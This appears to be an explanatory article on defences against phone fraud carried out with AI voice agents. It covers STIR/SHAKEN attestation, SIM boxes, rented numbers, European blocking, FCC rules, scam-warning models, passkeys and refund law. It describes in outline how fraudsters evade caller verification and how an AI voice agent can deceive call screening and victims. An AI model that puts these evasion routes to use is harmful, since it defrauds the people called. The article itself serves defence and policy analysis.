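When a bank calls a customer, the bank's phone company creates a short digital record containing the bank's number, the phone company's own name and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. It signs the record with a secret key and sends it with the message that sets up the call. The customer's phone company uses a matching public key to check who signed the record and that nobody has altered it. Only companies with a certificate from one of 11 approved organisations can sign.

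The grade is called an attestation level.

| Level | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the right to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B |

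If an AI voice agent calls the same customer and displays the bank's number, the agent's phone company should grade the call B or lower. The customer's phone company can use that grade in its software for labelling or blocking suspicious calls. It can't block every call graded B or C, because many legitimate calls get those grades too.

This defence can fail because the receiving company can check the signature but not whether the grade is right. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. That sample contains only spoofed calls that somebody identified, so it doesn't measure how many others the system deterred.

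### Older networks and calls from abroad

Signatures travel only over internet-based networks, and a call loses its signature when any part of its route uses older equipment. The FCC cites figures from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, showing that the share of calls arriving with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* show 41% of calls arriving signed, with 28.2% at level A, 3.9% at B and 8.9% at C. But TNS (2025), which sells anti-robocall services, found that 84% of traffic between the largest companies was signed in the first half of 2025.

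Some of the losses may be deliberate, since a phone company can route a call over older equipment to hide where it came from. The FCC proposes to ban this practice and to make companies block internet calls that reach them directly without a signature.

A call from abroad normally gets a C rating, because the company that brings it into the country doesn't know the caller. According to the American Bankers Association, scammers avoid that rating by setting up phone companies in the US. The first call starts in the US, and once the victim answers, a second call, over the internet, connects them to a scammer overseas. An AI voice agent makes the second call unnecessary, because the software can run on a US server.

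### Numbers that really belong to the caller

A criminal can also rent a number lawfully. The phone company knows its customer and has assigned the number, so it is correct to give the call an A, which confirms the caller's right to use the number but not the caller's honesty. The person who answers won't see the bank's number, but the caller can say it is the fraud team's direct line.

Resellers make the caller harder to identify, because the company that signs a call may know only the reseller, which may have sold the service on to another reseller. The FCC wants the company that deals directly with the caller to choose the grade. In April 2026 it also asked for comment on stricter identity checks for new and renewing customers. An earlier proposal, from October 2025, would require a verified name to accompany any A grade shown on the recipient's phone. An unfamiliar company name might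 put some people off, but a criminal could register a company with a reassuring name.

SIM boxes get past the check in much the same way. In the Latvian case that Europol described, each call from the 1,200 boxes would have come from a real SIM card with a real mobile number. In February 2026, TNS cited SIM boxes as one reason an A has become less trustworthy.

Mobile companies can look for signs of a SIM box, such as dozens of cards that stay in one place and make calls but never receive any. Gangs can respond by moving the boxes or spreading the calls over more cards. Governments can also make SIM cards harder to buy anonymously, though criminals also use stolen identities. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing or supplying SIM boxes (called "SIM farms" in British law) without a good reason.

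Caller verification can't stop callback phishing, the method ATHR's buyers use, because the victim places the call and the signature covers the victim's own number. An email filter might stop the message that contains the criminals' number, or a phone company might disconnect that number after complaints.

### Europe's preference for blocking

In October 2025, Europol's *Position Paper on Caller ID Spoofing* estimated that spoofing costs €850 million a year worldwide. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, and the figure looks low. Americans alone reported losing more than $2.1 billion to fake technical and customer support in 2025, although not all of those cases involved a spoofed number.

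Europol surveyed police in 23 countries and found that they struggled to get information from phone companies and lacked suitable laws. It proposes:

- a system for tracing a call back from one phone company to the next across borders
- checks on calls that arrive from abroad but display a domestic number
- shared lists of numbers that should never make outgoing calls
- common rules on which company must block a false call, possibly with the burden of proof on the company.

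Europol does not recommend STIR/SHAKEN for everyone, because it may conflict with national laws or European privacy rules. It points to Finland, where phone companies block calls from abroad that display a Finnish number unless they can verify them. To let Finns who are travelling call home, the receiving company checks with the caller's home network whether the phone is abroad.

In July 2021, before the scheme began, the Finnish phone company Elisa found that up to 90% of incoming foreign calls on weekdays were fraudulent. Europol says such measures have reduced spoofing, but gives no figure for Finland after the scheme began. The Finnish check can't stop calls from a SIM box inside the country or foreign calls that display a foreign number.

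The EU has no common system. France requires phone companies to sign calls using a version of STIR/SHAKEN, while other countries rely on blocking or have done little. In May 2026, Kaehl was still presenting Europol's proposals to EU telecoms regulators (*Call Traceback and Number Identification*).

In the UK, the regulator Ofcom decided in February 2024 not to introduce signing for the time being. Its guidance tells companies to block most calls from abroad that display a UK landline number. Calls displaying UK mobile numbers are harder to block because some come from real customers roaming abroad. In November 2025 the largest mobile networks promised that within a year they would stop foreign call centres from spoofing UK numbers.

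### New US rules

The FCC's May proposals include a base fine of $1,000 for each call with an improper grade. ViKing's malicious calls cost less than 40 cents each, so even rare fines could make careless signing unprofitable for a phone company. The proposals were still open for comment in August 2026, when STI-GA, which oversees call signing, responded in *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026).

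In November 2026, the FCC adopted rules requiring internet phone companies to obtain new national security certifications before they can get phone numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Mack (2026) reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* that the FCC had also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access.

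The same month, the FCC cut off eight phone companies that had ignored requests to trace illegal calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). Other companies had two days to stop accepting traffic from the eight. These measures put pressure on phone companies that tolerate fraud, but a criminal can still sign up with one that follows the rules.

### Screening and warnings on the phone

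Some Google and Apple phones can answer an unknown caller and ask who is calling and why before the owner picks up. A scripted call bot may play its message to the screening software without ever reaching the owner. An AI voice agent can give a false name and a plausible reason, so screening probably works less well against it.

Other software listens during the call and warns the phone's owner if the conversation resembles a scam. It doesn't depend on the caller's number, so it can help when scammers use rented numbers or SIM boxes. *ScriptMind* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system in South Korea, using a language model trained on 571 real cases in which criminals posed as prosecutors. The model judges whether a conversation is a scam and predicts what the caller will say next.

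The best version classified 98% of test conversations correctly, with false alarms and missed scams each making up about 1% of the total. Half of the researchers' data came from genuine police calls. If the test had the same balance, the system wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine calls as scams. Among 1,000 calls that included 10 scams, a system with those error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 20 genuine calls. Everyday calls may be easier to recognise than a police summons, so the number of false alarms in practice could be lower.

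Kim and colleagues then played a scripted prosecutor call to 98 people. One group got no warnings, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw the model's predictions throughout. The table gives the average suspicion scores.

| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Step-by-step warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing the false case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
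| Alleging the listener's involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Setting up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asking for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Announcing a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The differences between the three groups were statistically significant only in the last two stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that step-by-step warnings work better than a single one, and they found no significant difference between a single warning and none. But the single warning didn't appear until the fourth stage, and from then on the two warned groups scored almost the same. The results are better evidence that warnings raise suspicion than that repeating them helps.

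The participants knew that the caller might be a scammer, and the researchers measured suspicion, not whether people hung up. A real victim may also be holding the phone to their ear and miss a warning on the screen. Kim and colleagues point out that scammers can use false court documents to persuade victims to ignore a warning, and an AI voice agent could have an explanation ready for every victim.

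### Detecting synthetic speech

Other software looks for traces that speech generators leave in the sound. Phone lines carry a narrow range of frequencies and compress the audio, which removes some of those traces. Detectors also tend to do worse on voices from generators that weren't in their training data, and new ones keep appearing.

Even a perfect detector of AI voices would not show whether a call is fraudulent, because lawful businesses also use them for appointments, deliveries and customer service. If 50 of every 1,000 AI callers were criminals, blocking all synthetic speech would also stop 950 lawful callers. Detection is more useful when the caller claims to be a relative, because a real relative has no obvious reason to use a synthetic voice.

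### Protecting the account and the money

A bank can let customers check in its app whether it is calling them. The British bank Monzo, for example, shows whether a member of its staff is on the phone with the customer. A faked number or a convincing voice can't change what the app displays. But the customer has to remember to check, and the app can't verify a caller who claims to be a tax official or a grandson.

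Passkeys replace the one-time passcode that the agent in the false bank call needed. A passkey is a secret key, usually stored on the customer's phone or computer, that proves the customer's identity to the bank's website. Customers unlock it with a fingerprint, face or PIN and never see the key itself, so they can't read it out to a caller. It also won't work on a fake bank website, because the device ties it to the real site's address.

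Passkeys are strong protection against account theft, though a criminal can look for a weaker way in, such as a recovery process that still uses codes. They give little protection to a victim who believes the caller's story, because the caller can persuade the victim to log in and send the money, or to install software that gives the caller control of the computer.

European law treats these two kinds of theft differently. A transfer made by the criminal is usually an unauthorised payment. According to *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice's press release on a judgment of 15 October, a bank must refund such a payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, which it must report to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money later, but it has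 to prove gross negligence. The case involved a fake website and about €700, but the same principle should apply when a caller obtains the login details.

Customers who are deceived into sending money themselves have had less protection. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced an agreement on a new regulation in November 2025. Under the regulation, a bank must refund the full amount if a fraudster poses as the bank and the customer tells both the police and the bank, PYMNTS reported. Berryman (2026) notes in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the regulation on 29 October 2026. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

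Since October 2024, the UK has required banks to refund many deceptive transfers, generally up to £85,000, whether or not the caller posed as a bank. This gives banks a financial reason to delay suspicious transfers, but it doesn't stop the calls.

### Suppliers and the law

Companies that sell AI voices can check their customers' identities and refuse to clone a voice without its owner's consent. OpenAI's restrictions on custom voices are one example. Such checks work only against criminals who need that supplier, and some speech and language models run on a buyer's own computer, where no company can cut off access. But Europol says criminals often rely on public models, so suppliers may still be able to catch some of them by monitoring for misuse.

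US robocall law generally requires callers to get a person's consent before calling them with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the message must identify who is responsible for the call. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The EU AI Act requires AI providers to design their systems so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.

Fraudsters will ignore these duties, but the duties give authorities another offence to pursue and set a standard for lawful companies. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes changes that took effect on 25 November 2026, including one that makes it easier for banks to send fraud alerts. Genuine alerts can stop thefts, but they may also make an automated call about "unusual activity" seem more normal.

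### Bots that waste scammers' time

In November 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI voice agent that plays a talkative grandmother and keeps scammers on the line. O2 said that some calls had lasted 40 minutes. This works against human callers, who can't deceive anyone else while they're talking to Daisy. A criminal's AI voice agent can hold many conversations at once, so it can still call other victims. At GPT-Live's price, a 40-minute call would cost the criminal about $2 for the voice, and it might cost the defender just as much. The criminal can also program the agent to hang up after ten minutes.

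### Hanging up and calling back

The simplest protection against a fake bank call is to hang up and dial the number on the back of the bank card. In the UK, dialling 159 also reaches most large banks. Spoofing changes the number displayed on an incoming call but doesn't affect where an outgoing call goes, so this defence works whether the caller was a person or an AI voice agent, and whether the number was spoofed, rented or from a SIM box.

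People who hang up to call back need a number that didn't come from the caller, an unexpected email or an advertisement in search results. Even then, the call may not reach the right place, as some Android malware aimed at South Korean bank customers redirected their calls to criminals. The harder problem is that a skilled caller gives people reasons not to hang up, such as a transfer that will supposedly go through within minutes. In the ViKing study, volunteers guarded the chief executive's number much better when their instructions listed direct phone numbers as information to protect, so specific advice such as "Never read a code to someone who calls you" is probably more useful than "beware of scams".

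Calling back also works when a relative seems to be in trouble, but the relative may not answer. The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word in advance, since a caller can clone a grandson's voice without knowing the word. The word should be one that nobody could find on social media, and the person who answers the call must ask for it without giving hints. A frightened grandparent may forget to ask, or accept the excuse that the grandson is too upset to remember.
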